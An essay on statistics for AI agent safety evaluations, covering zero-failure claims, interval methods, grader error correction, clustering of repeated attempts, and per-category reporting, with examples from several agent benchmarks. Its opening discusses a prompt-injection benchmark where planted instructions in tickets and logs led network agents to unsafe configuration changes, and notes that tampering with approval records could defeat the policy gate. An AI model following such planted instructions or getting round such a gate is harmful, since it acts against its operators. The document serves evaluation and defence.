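When a paper reports zero failures, readers also need to check what the runs were. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate computer networks and read tickets, logs and chat messages in which an attacker may have planted instructions. One defence was a "policy gate", a program that lets an agent change the network's configuration only if a separate, trusted record shows a matching approval. With the gate in place, none of 240 attacks led to an unsafe action, compared with 82.5% without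 any defence. The paper gives a Wilson upper limit of 1.58%, which is 3.84/243.84.

The arithmetic is right, but the 240 attacks are 80 scenarios given once to each of three models. If a scenario that defeats the gate with one model tends to defeat it with the others, the 240 results provide less information than 240 independent tests would. Each model's result is 0/80, with an upper limit of 4.6%.

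Another defence in the study shows why it matters to separate results by model. In this defence, a second call to the same language model judged whether each proposed action was safe. Overall, 24 of the 240 attacks (10%) still succeeded: 0/80 for Llama3.1-8B, 1/80 for Mistral-7B and 23/80 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's result alone would suggest a true rate below 5%, but the observed rate for Qwen was 29%.

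The gate is also deterministic code. If attackers can't alter the approval records, it will block every unapproved configuration change, however many runs the evaluator adds. Shayoni and colleagues state this condition. The 1.58% limit is therefore best read as applying to other attack scenarios of the same kind. It does not include the risk of tampering with the records, which could be the larger risk in practice.

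### Planning a zero claim

Most evaluators choose the number of runs from a budget or from the difference they hope to detect between systems. When the aim is to show that something almost never happens, the claim determines how many runs are needed. *ANI-Gamut* sets its number of runs this way. The benchmark gives agents network configuration tasks through different kinds of interface, from a raw command line to a structured service request, and records whether each run damaged any existing service. Each damaging run counts once, however many services it breaks.

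The researchers want a deployable agent to have a damage probability of about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes about 300,000 runs without damage. At $1.84 per run, the average price on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one cell would cost about $550,000. The researchers therefore plan to support the weaker claim that the probability is below 1%.

The published results come from a pilot with cells of 20, 6 and 4 runs. No run damaged an existing service, so the tables show a damage-free rate of 1.00 for every cell, without an interval. The upper limits of the 95% Wilson intervals for the damage rate are 16% for 20 runs, 39% for 6 and 49% for 4.

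The same six runs per interface were enough to show a very large difference in success on one task, even though they couldn't rule out a damage rate of one in three. Agents succeeded in 0/6 runs with the raw command line and 6/6 with the structured interface. The Wilson intervals for these success rates, 0% to 39% and 61% to 100%, don't overlap.

*ANI-Gamut* also gives a reason for the zeros. The test network kept each customer's traffic separate, so a careless change for one customer could not affect the others. More runs on this network would lower the interval's upper limit, but an operator would learn little from them about a network where customers share a firewall.

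Planning for exactly zero unsafe runs is risky, because a good agent can still fail the test. An agent with a true unsafe rate of 0.2%, far below the 1% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 299 safe runs in a row. An evaluator can instead plan 473 runs and accept at most one unsafe run, which supports the same one-sided claim that the rate is below 1%. The same agent then passes 76% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the rule before the first run. Extending the test to 473 runs after seeing an unsafe run at number 250 gives the agent a second chance, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

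### How the methods perform in simulations

Statisticians have known for decades that the Wald interval is unreliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that its coverage is erratic even in samples that textbooks treat as large enough. For samples of up to 40, they recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval, and they considered the Clopper-Pearson interval too conservative for most purposes.

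Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) were usually much too narrow in small language-model tests. Their position paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, recommends both frequentist and Bayesian replacements.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared more methods and built the results into *evalstats*, a free Python package that chooses an interval automatically. For pass-or-fail data, the simulation used 12 true rates from 2% to 98% and samples of up to 100 items, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination. Because the true rate was known, Arawjo could count how often each interval contained it:

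| Method | Average coverage | Coverage with 15 items | Lowest coverage in any setting | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 69.4% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 96.3% | 89.0% | 20.2 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

When events are rare, a 95% Wald interval can easily have a coverage of only 16.6%. With a true rate of 2% and 10 items, 82% of samples contain no event, and each of these gives a zero-width interval at 0%, which excludes the true rate. Even with 100 items, the Wald interval's coverage averaged only 91.3%.

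Simulated data may be harsher than real data, so Arawjo also drew small samples from full benchmark results and treated the full result as the truth. With 15 items, the Wald interval contained the full result 84.9% of the time and the Wilson interval 96.1%. This gap is smaller than in the simulations but still large enough to matter.

The bootstrap's poor result will surprise many users because the method seems to make no assumptions. It draws many new samples from the observed runs, with replacement, and takes the spread of their rates as the interval. If all 20 runs in a cell were safe, every new sample is also 20 safe runs, so the interval again has zero width. Refinements don't solve this for pass-or-fail data. With 15 items, intervals from BCa, a version many people regard as an improvement, covered the true rate only 67.8% of the time. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals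 for samples below 100.

The sources differ mainly on which of the good methods to prefer. Wilson and Jeffreys performed almost equally well in the simulation, and *evalstats* defaults to Wilson because Arawjo prefers frequentist methods. Arawjo acknowledges that Bayesian intervals fit how people tend to read a 95% interval, but points out that users find priors hard to choose and that many readers expect frequentist results.

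The choice of prior matters a great deal for clean cells. After 0/20, the Jeffreys prior gives an upper limit of 11.7%, while a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, gives 16.1%. Both priors are meant to be neutral, yet their limits differ by more than four percentage points. The difference would be negligible in absolute terms after 0/200, but with so few runs, an evaluator who uses a Bayesian interval should name the prior beside it.

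Wilson is a sensible default for a table of cells, because its coverage is close to 95% and anyone can recompute it with a calculator. Clopper-Pearson is better for a claim that a rate is below some limit, where being wrong has serious consequences, because its coverage is at least 95% for every true rate. Their upper limits at 0/20 differ by less than one percentage point, so the choice between them matters far less than avoiding Wald.

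*Evalstats* also does not print statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes the cutoff as loosely based on the simulations, in which controlling false positives reduced statistical power the most at a sample size of 15. Applied to the invented dataset, the cutoff would remove the intervals for Model B's categories 1 and 6, which have 12 scored runs each. It makes sense for a general-purpose tool, whose users run many kinds of test, but for a single unsafe rate the Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds at any sample size. Printing "12/12, 73.5% to 100%" seems better than omitting the interval, because it shows readers both how bad the result was and how little data it is based on.

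### When the grader gives wrong verdicts

The intervals so far treat every verdict as correct, but language-model graders sometimes flag a harmless run or pass a harmful one.

Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe runs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of truly safe runs that it passes. If the true unsafe rate is *p*, the rate that the grader reports will on average be

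*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and an agent is truly unsafe in 2% of its runs. In 1,000 runs, 20 are unsafe, and the grader correctly flags 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 safe runs. The reported rate is therefore 67/1,000, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. Only 27% of the flagged runs are unsafe.

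When unsafe runs are rare, false alarms dominate because the grader has many more safe runs to misjudge. If an agent is safe in all 20 runs of a cell, this grader still has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. Model A's result in category 2 was 1/20, which is the number of false alarms we would expect if it never did anything unsafe, so the formula corrects the observed 5% to 0%.

Correcting for the same grader's errors would hardly change the estimate for a cell with a high rate. For 5/19, the corrected rate is 25.1% instead of 26.3%, and applying the formula to the Wilson limits gives 8.0% to 51.5% instead of 11.8% to 48.8%. The interval is wider because the formula divides by 0.85 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1).

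Clean cells have the opposite problem, since the grader may have missed something. If the grader has 70% sensitivity and never raises a false alarm, an upper limit of 16.1% on the reported rate becomes an upper limit of 16.1/0.7, or 23.0%, on the true rate. Correcting for a grader that does raise false alarms can produce impossible rates. For the grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 0/20 gives −5.9% and 12/12 gives 112%. Analysts usually cut these off at 0% and 100%, but such results mainly show that the cell is too small for the correction.

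### Uncertainty about the grader itself

Evaluators have to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity by having people judge some of the runs it scored. Suppose people judge 40 runs safe and the grader passes 38 of them. The estimated specificity is 95%, with a Wilson interval from 83.5% to 98.6%. The interval for the false alarm rate therefore runs from 1.4% to 16.5%.

Suppose the grader flags eight of a model's 120 runs, a reported rate of 6.7%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected rate is 2.0%. With a specificity of 98.6% it is 6.0%, and with 83.5% it falls below zero. Uncertainty about the specificity, which comes from the small human-labelled set, therefore leaves a range of 0% to 6%, not counting sampling error in the 120 runs or uncertainty about the sensitivity.

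An approximate formula for the variance shows where the uncertainty comes from. If people judged *m*₁ unsafe runs and *m*₀ safe ones, and Se and Sp stand for sensitivity and specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*² · Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

When *p* is small, the factor *p*² almost removes the sensitivity term and leaves the specificity term at nearly full weight. In this example, with 10 unsafe runs also judged, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points. An unlimited number of agent runs would reduce it only to 4.0, so the money is better spent on human judgements. The formula uses the same bell-curve approximation as the Wald interval, so it is suitable for deciding where to direct effort but not for computing the published limits.

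Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between categories. A grader that reliably detects leaked passwords may be poor at detecting misleading emails, so using values measured in one category can make another category's estimate worse.

In a small benchmark, a reviewer can often avoid the correction by reading selected records. Model A has 30 flagged runs and 86 passed ones. Suppose a reviewer reads all the flagged runs and confirms that 26 were unsafe, then reads 40 randomly chosen passed runs and finds one that was unsafe. Scaling that one up to all 86 passed runs gives 86/40, or 2.15 missed runs, so the estimated unsafe rate is (26 + 2.15)/116, or 24.3%. The Wilson interval for 1/40 allows up to 11 missed runs among the 86, so the true rate for these 116 runs could be as high as 32%. For a single cell of 20, the reviewer can read every run.

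### Combining human and machine verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a more general way to correct a grader with a small set of human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Arawjo adapted it to the tests and intervals in *evalstats*. People judge a random sample of the runs and the grader judges all of them. The estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate in the other runs − grader's rate in the sample)

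The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the method sets it from the data according to how well the grader predicts the human verdicts.

Suppose a model has 120 runs, and people judge 30 of them and find six unsafe (20.0%). The grader flags nine of those 30 (30.0%) and 24 of the other 90 (26.7%). With λ = 1, the estimate is 20.0 + 26.7 − 30.0, or 16.7%. With λ = 0, the grader's verdicts have no effect, and the estimate is the human rate of 20.0%. The 30 runs that people judged show how far off the grader is, and the grader's verdicts on the other 90 show whether those 30 happened to include unusually many unsafe runs.

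PPI gives about the same estimate as subtracting the grader's average error by hand, but its interval also includes the uncertainty in that error.

Arawjo measures the benefit as an effective number of human labels:

human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels/all runs))

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. With 30 labels, 120 runs and ρ² = 0.4, the result is 43, so using the grader is equivalent to having about 13 extra human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and a ρ² of at least 0.4, and advises against using a grader if ρ² is below 0.2.

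These thresholds are harder to meet when unsafe runs are rare. The grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a ρ² of 0.70 if 25% of runs are unsafe, but only 0.23 if 2% are. At 2%, a random sample of 30 runs also has a 55% chance of containing no unsafe runs, in which case it provides no evidence about how often the grader misses them.

PPI therefore works for totals but not for single cells. *Evalstats* requires at least 50 graded items and 15 human labels before it applies the correction. Someone who has already read 15 of a cell's 20 records would do better to read the other five. PPI also needs the human-labelled runs to be a simple random sample, so an evaluator can't use labels from a reviewer who read mainly the suspicious runs. If someone adjusts the grader's instructions after seeing its mistakes on the labelled runs, the evaluator needs a fresh sample, because the old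 one will understate the grader's errors.

### Why high agreement isn't enough

Agreement with people is a poor measure of a grader when unsafe rates are low. If 2% of runs are unsafe, a grader that passes everything agrees with people on 98% of runs but never finds any harm. The grader in the earlier example agrees on 95%, although nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong. Many studies still report good agreement and then analyse the grader's verdicts as if they were correct.

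Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance alone would produce, and it gives that second grader a lower score of 0.40. Even a grader with a high kappa can bias a comparison. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems that were truly equal, using graders that favoured one of them, and counted how often a standard test wrongly declared a difference. The expected rate is 5%. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but one setting with a kappa of 0.81, which researchers commonly call "almost perfect", still gave false positives about 37% of the time.

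For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because an inconsistent grader adds so much noise that the test rarely detects any difference, while a consistent grader with a small bias adds little noise, so the test detects the bias as a difference between the systems.

The same problem appears in real data. Six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average agreed with human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, usually called "substantial". A test on the models' scores found a clear difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002, where *p* is the chance of a gap this large if the topics were equal), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). After the models' scores were corrected with PPI, using 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant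 (*p* = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random sets of labels, and the corrected test found a difference in 5.0% of them, which is the intended error rate.

The strength of the warning depends partly on how Arawjo built the tests. In some simulations with real verdicts, the uncorrected tests gave false positives 57% to 97% of the time, but each system had a different grader, which a careful benchmark designer would avoid. Using one grader for all systems removes that source of bias from comparisons, but the rate in any single cell can still be wrong. A grader that flags 5% of safe runs for every model raises every model's rate.

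Even if the grader and a person agree on all 30 runs they both judged, the Wilson upper limit on their disagreement rate is 11.4%, which is higher than many of the unsafe rates that benchmarks are meant to measure. *Evalstats* currently treats such a grader as error-free. Until that changes, Arawjo suggests adding two invented runs to each condition's labelled set, one false alarm and one missed unsafe run, and disclosing them. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the interval then allows for grader errors that 30 runs were too few to reveal.

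## Computing an interval for the aggregate rate

Model A's aggregate unsafe rate is 25.9% (30 of 116 scored runs), with a plain Wilson interval of 18.8% to 34.5%. This interval assumes that the runs are independent and share one unsafe rate, but they are repeated attempts at 60 tasks in six very different categories. Whether the interval is too narrow or too wide depends on what the 25.9% is meant to estimate.

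### These tasks, or tasks like these

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this choice, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. An unsafe rate can likewise describe either the fixed set or the wider population.

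Suppose a benchmark has *T* tasks with *m* attempts at each, and the agent is unsafe on task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. If the tasks are fixed, the result of a repeat can differ only because the agent behaves differently:

variance = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / (*Tm*)

If the tasks stand for a population, a repeat would also use other tasks, which might be harder or easier:

variance = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / (*Tm*) + variance of *p*ᵢ / *T*

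More attempts shrink the first term but not the second. The interval around the same 25.9% must therefore be wider if the figure is used to estimate the rate on new tasks.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* summarises the work and compares the intervals on one benchmark, a set of science questions called GPQA-Diamond. Estimated accuracies were similar for the fixed questions and for the population of questions (generalized accuracy), but the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the population. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. It gives valid intervals for the population but needlessly wide ones for the fixed questions.

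With one attempt per task, an evaluator can't separate the two terms. Suppose an agent attempts 10 tasks once each and acts unsafely on five. It may have a 50% chance of acting unsafely on every task, in which case the rate would vary between repeats with a standard error of 16 points. Or it may always act unsafely on five tasks and never on the others, in which case every repeat would give exactly 50%. The evaluator can still compute an interval for the population, because that requires only the total variance, but the fixed-task interval requires repeated attempts on at least some tasks.

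Treating the tasks as fixed is right for checking whether an update changed an agent's behaviour on a standard test, but most published safety claims are about a wider population of tasks. That population is hypothetical, because nobody draws benchmark tasks at random from real work. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated email, calendar and document services, notes that its 24 safety tasks were designed to elicit violations and that rates on ordinary tasks could differ. Its intervals therefore apply at best to other tasks written in the same way.

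### Three averages

The aggregate can be an average over runs, cells or tasks. Computing the last of these requires knowing which attempts belonged to the same task. Suppose Model A's results were as follows:

| Category | Both attempts unsafe | One of each | Both safe | Only one attempt scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 (safe) |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
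| 5 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 (safe) |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 (one unsafe, one safe) |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 37 | 4 |

The pooled rate is 25.9% and the cell-averaged rate is 26.6%. The task-averaged rate, which averages the attempts at each task and then averages the 60 results, is 25.8%. The three are close because Model A lost only four runs and every category has the same number of tasks. They can differ a lot in a benchmark with 50 tasks in one category and five in another, where the pooled rate mostly reflects the large category.

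In *Inspect*, *grouped()* reports a rate for each category and an overall rate. UK AISI explains that it computes the overall rate over all samples by default, and that the setting *all="groups"* averages the category rates instead. *Inspect* normally combines the attempts at each task first, so its default overall rate for Model A would be the task average of 25.8% rather than the pooled rate.

All these averages are weighted averages of cells. If *w*_c is the weight of cell *c*, the weights add up to 1 and the cells share no tasks, then

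variance of the aggregate = sum of *w*_c² × variance of the rate in cell *c*

The six cells have equal weights, so the formula divides each cell's variance by 36. It leaves out differences between the categories because a repeat with the same six categories would contain the same differences. The runs within a cell are not independent, but if every run were, the cell-averaged rate would have a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 4.1 for a binomial sample of 116 runs.

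### Why 120 runs are worth fewer

Two attempts at the same task share its wording, files and trap. If all attempts were independent with an unsafe rate of 25.9%, I would expect Model A's verdicts to differ on about 21.5 of the 56 tasks with two scored attempts. They differed on only nine. The correlation between attempts at the same task is therefore about 1 − 9/21.5, or 0.58, which I round to 0.6.

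The design effect states how much such a correlation increases the variance. With *m* attempts per task and a correlation of ρ between them, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For two attempts and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1.6, so 120 runs give the same precision as 120/1.6 = 75 independent ones. Model A's 116 scored runs are equivalent to about 72.5 independent runs. Using that number in the Wilson formula, with the rate still at 25.9%, gives an interval of 17.2% to 37.0% instead of 18.8% to 34.5%.

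If ρ is 0, all 120 runs count as independent, but if ρ is 1, the second attempt at each task adds nothing and the 120 runs give only as much information as 60 independent ones. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new tasks, and can afford both 120 runs and the writing of extra tasks, would therefore do better with 120 tasks attempted once than with 60 attempted twice.

Intervals for single cells need the same correction. In Model A's category 1, which had no unsafe runs, 20 runs at a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 12.5 independent runs, which raises the Wilson upper limit from 16.1% to 23.5%. The evaluator has to take the correlation from other categories or earlier models, because a cell with no unsafe runs can't be used to estimate it.

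### Clustered standard errors

Instead of assuming a correlation, an evaluator can measure its effect in the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave the first widely used account of how to do this for language models, with a method borrowed from the social sciences. The input is one row per scored run, with a verdict (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and a label for its cluster, here the task. The procedure is:

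1. Compute the mean and the ordinary standard error.
2. Subtract the mean from every verdict.
3. For each pair of runs in the same cluster, multiply the two differences. Add up the products, counting each pair twice.
4. Divide the sum by the square of the number of runs, add the squared ordinary standard error, and take the square root.

For Model A, a task with two unsafe attempts contributes 0.74 × 0.74, a task with two safe attempts contributes 0.26 × 0.26, and a task with one of each contributes −0.74 × 0.26. Agreement between attempts makes the sum positive, which raises the standard error from 4.1 to 5.1 points.

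In Miller's examples from ordinary language-model tests, the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on one reading test and by 3.05 on another, where many questions shared a passage. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates 250 school maths questions into several languages to make 2,500. By my arithmetic, those 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

Miller also recommends a shortcut for repeated attempts, which is to average the attempts at each task and then compute an ordinary standard error from the task averages. This again gives 5.1 points for Model A. Miller warns against computing an ordinary standard error from all the attempts as if each were a new question.

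Extra attempts at each task soon add little. In an example where task difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller shows that two attempts per task cut the variance by a third compared with one attempt, and six cut it by five-ninths. Even unlimited attempts would cut it by only two-thirds, because the differences between tasks remain.

### Choosing the cluster

The cluster should be the largest unit that a repeat of the experiment would draw afresh. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* grouped runs by the unit it renamed or reworded in each benchmark, which was the tool in ASB, the case in a second benchmark and the original case behind a set of variants in a third. ASB's result files had no task identifiers and listed runs in the order they finished, so the researchers had to combine the five task outcomes for each tool and repetition before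 comparing versions, which a task column would have made unnecessary.

For Model A, different choices give very different standard errors from the same 116 verdicts:

| What a repeat would change | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's behaviour, on the same 60 tasks | 2.7 points |
| Also the tasks, with ten new ones in each category | 4.0 points |
| Also how many tasks come from each category | 5.1 points |
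| Also the categories themselves | 11.5 points |

These intervals are for the task-averaged rate. The first row relies on the nine tasks whose attempts had different outcomes, and uses the average variance of the other tasks for the four tasks with a single scored attempt. The last row treats the six categories as a random sample of possible harms.

I would use the second row for most safety benchmarks, because the evaluator chose the categories deliberately but could have written other tasks. It gives an interval of about 18% to 34%, which is close to the plain Wilson interval only because two errors in the plain interval roughly cancel. The plain interval ignores the correlation between attempts, which makes it too narrow, and the fixed mix of categories, which makes it too wide. The design-effect interval of 17.2% to 37.0% corrects only the first error, so it is still too wide. Part of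 the 0.6 correlation it uses exists only because some categories are much more dangerous than others. It is a reasonable cautious choice when an evaluator lacks the task-level results.

### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap works like the ordinary bootstrap, but resamples whole tasks instead of single runs. It starts from the same table of runs and cluster labels:

1. Draw 60 tasks at random from the 60, with replacement.
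2. Take every run of each drawn task and compute the aggregate rate.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

To keep the category mix fixed, the evaluator draws ten tasks from each category instead.

The method is convenient when the aggregate is complicated. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) resampled whole tasks 5,000 times, keeping each task's matched cells together, and computed a cell-weighted mean each time. It reports 90% intervals, which are narrower than 95% intervals from the same data. Some of its secondary comparisons resample cells instead of tasks, so readers can't compare the widths of those intervals directly with the main ones. Zhou and colleagues resampled the 76 source tasks behind their 328 attack cases and checked whether giving each source task equal weight changed the results.

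*ClawsBench* ran each of its 24 safety tasks five times, or about 120 runs per condition. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the main harness with all aids enabled, the unsafe rate was 23%, with a cluster bootstrap interval of 8% to 40%. A Wilson interval that treated the runs as independent would be about 17% to 32%, less than half as wide. The published interval is about as wide as a Wilson interval for 24 runs, so the repeats seem to have added very little information about the unsafe rate on new tasks.

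The bootstrap can still produce zero-width intervals when it resamples whole tasks. Without the aids, five of the six models had no unsafe runs, and the published interval for each is 0% to 0%. A Wilson interval that counts each of the 24 tasks once would have an upper limit of 13.8%.

The gap between clustered and plain intervals can be much larger. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) had four models play strategic games against opponents of ten levels of sophistication. Each model played each combination of game, opponent and type of information 20 times, for about 3,200 trials per model. Intervals from resampling whole combinations were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals across the four models, and 7.6 times as wide for the pooled result.

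With 20 repeats in a cluster, clustering can widen the interval by a factor of at most √20, or about 4.5, so a factor of 4.1 means the repeats were almost copies of one another. The pooled factor can be higher because each combination then contains 20 trials from each of four models, and the models tended to succeed and fail on the same combinations. By my calculation, pooling quadrupled the number of trials but left the effective number at around 200. The wide intervals are right for a claim about other games and opponents of this kind, but far too wide for a claim about only the combinations that Zhang and Sarkar tested.

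### Too few clusters

Both methods estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample, so they fail when there are few of them. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly. In a maths benchmark built from templates, Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from varying numbers of templates and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the score on the full pool:

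| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

Every row has the same number of problems, and the interval that treats them as independent has nearly the same width in each row. Adding problems from the same templates hardly helps, since Qiu calculates that going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

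In a second test, on 40 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the cluster bootstrap's coverage fell from 91% with eight code repositories to 53% with two and 0% with one. With one repository, every resample is the original sample, so the interval has no width.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation from other data, such as a pilot or earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and multiply the width of the plain interval by the square root of the design effect. With a correlation of 0.74 and ten problems per template, the factor is 2.8. For scores based on single attempts, this brought coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated samples. The correlation depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so a value from earlier models is only a planning estimate for a new one. The results also come from capability tests in which success was fairly common, so coverage may not be as good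 for a safety benchmark with two unsafe runs.

An evaluator should also label sources carefully. Qiu grouped the problems of a third benchmark by subject and difficulty, and the formula fitted well even though the problems in a group did not share a source. Once every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the plain interval had 99% coverage. Harm categories can mislead in the same way if the benchmark's design fixes their mix.

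### Mixed models

A mixed model describes how the unsafe rate varies from task to task. A simple version for a safety benchmark is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = baseline + category effect + task effect

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of an unsafe act, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1. The category effects are fixed numbers, while the task effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a spread that the model estimates. This is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM).

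The input is one row per scored run, with its verdict, task and category. Software finds the baseline, category effects and spread that best fit the verdicts. The evaluator then computes the aggregate by averaging the predicted unsafe rate over the bell curve of task effects within each category, and then over the categories. This step is easy to get wrong. If the typical task has an unsafe rate of 12% and the task effects have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the average rate is about 22%, because a minority of dangerous tasks raises it.

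In the NIST tests, GLMMs gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from plain averaging, with narrower intervals. They also estimate the difficulty of each question, which can help identify faulty ones, and separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but on the set about reading tables, they were more consistent on each question and varied more between questions. An evaluator would get more from adding new questions to the table-reading set and from running extra attempts at each question in the other set.

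The narrower intervals depend on stronger assumptions, as NIST acknowledges. A bell curve may fit badly if an agent always falls for some traps and never for others, and ten tasks per category are barely enough to test the fit. Category 1 also has no unsafe runs, so its best-fitting category effect is minus infinity. Estimates that pool information across cells can avoid this, but with six small categories I would use the simpler clustered methods for the aggregate and a GLMM as a check.

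### Intervals in *Inspect*

Inspect has two functions for intervals. The general one, `ci()`, can compute a cluster bootstrap but defaults to a Student-t interval, which is wider than the usual ±1.96 standard errors when there are few clusters. For verdicts of 0 or 1, UK AISI recommends `ci_wilson()`. If the evaluator names a cluster variable, this function replaces the number of runs with an effective sample size derived from the clustered standard error.

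The natural derivation is to find how many independent runs would have the same standard error:

effective size = *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / (clustered standard error)²

For Model A's pooled rate, the effective sample size is 0.192/0.051², or about 74 runs, and the Wilson interval is 17.3% to 36.9%. This is nearly the same as the result from the rounded correlation of 0.6. In a cell with no unsafe runs, the formula becomes 0/0, so the evaluator has to get a correlation from elsewhere.

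Once *Inspect* has averaged the attempts, a task with one safe and one unsafe attempt has a score of 0.5, but *ci_wilson()* is designed for scores of 0 or 1. To cluster single attempts by task, the evaluator has to turn the averaging off and include a task label in the metadata. UK AISI's worked example clusters by a variable called "category". Doing the same for Model A would leave six clusters, and a t interval would extend nearly 30 points on either side of the estimate. That interval would describe uncertainty about new kinds of harm, which is rarely what the evaluator wants to report.

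### Many repeats of one scenario

In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same account of an injury after a quarrel through a voice app, a text app and a direct programming interface. They collected 30 responses for each of the 12 combinations of model and interface, and published a Wilson interval for each combination. Grok told the user to seek medical care in 10 of 30 responses through the voice app and in all 30 through the text app. The Wilson intervals, 19% to 51% and 89% to 100%, do not overlap, which is good evidence that the two products responded differently to this account.

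The study is very weak evidence about how often Grok gives such advice to injured people in general. If responses to the same scenario had a correlation of 0.6, 30 of them would provide as much information as single responses to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent scenarios. The study can't estimate that correlation because it has only one scenario. Repeating the account 300 times would narrow the published intervals without strengthening the claim about injured people in general.

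Repeating a deterministic test doesn't reduce uncertainty, even about the test itself. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026) audits records from Praxa, a software pipeline for agents. One record covers seven prepared failures in which the system couldn't save its claim to an action. The old version went ahead with the action in all seven cases, and a proposed new version did so in none. The Wilson intervals for these rates are 65% to 100% and 0% to 35%.

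Creadore and Woakz confirmed the arithmetic but rejected the intervals as evidence about future failures, because nothing in the record showed that the seven cases had been drawn at random. Each case will also end the same way every time if the code and inputs stay the same, so running all seven twice would give 14/14 and raise the lower limit to 78% without adding any information. The count of 7/7 fully describes the test, and Creadore and Woakz gave no population intervals in their main results.

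### When a tight aggregate hides a dangerous category

Even a correct interval for the aggregate describes only the average across categories. Model A was unsafe in 14 of 18 scored runs in category 6, or 78%. The Wilson interval for that rate, without a correction for repeated attempts, is 55% to 91%. This is entirely above every interval for the aggregate except the one that treats the categories as random. The aggregate rate of 25.9% would badly mislead a company that plans to use the agent mainly for category 6 work.

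More runs would make the aggregate rate more precise but would not show how unsafe runs are distributed across categories. If the agent had been unsafe in all 18 scored runs in category 6, and in four runs in category 4 instead of eight, the total would still be 30/116, with the same plain Wilson interval.

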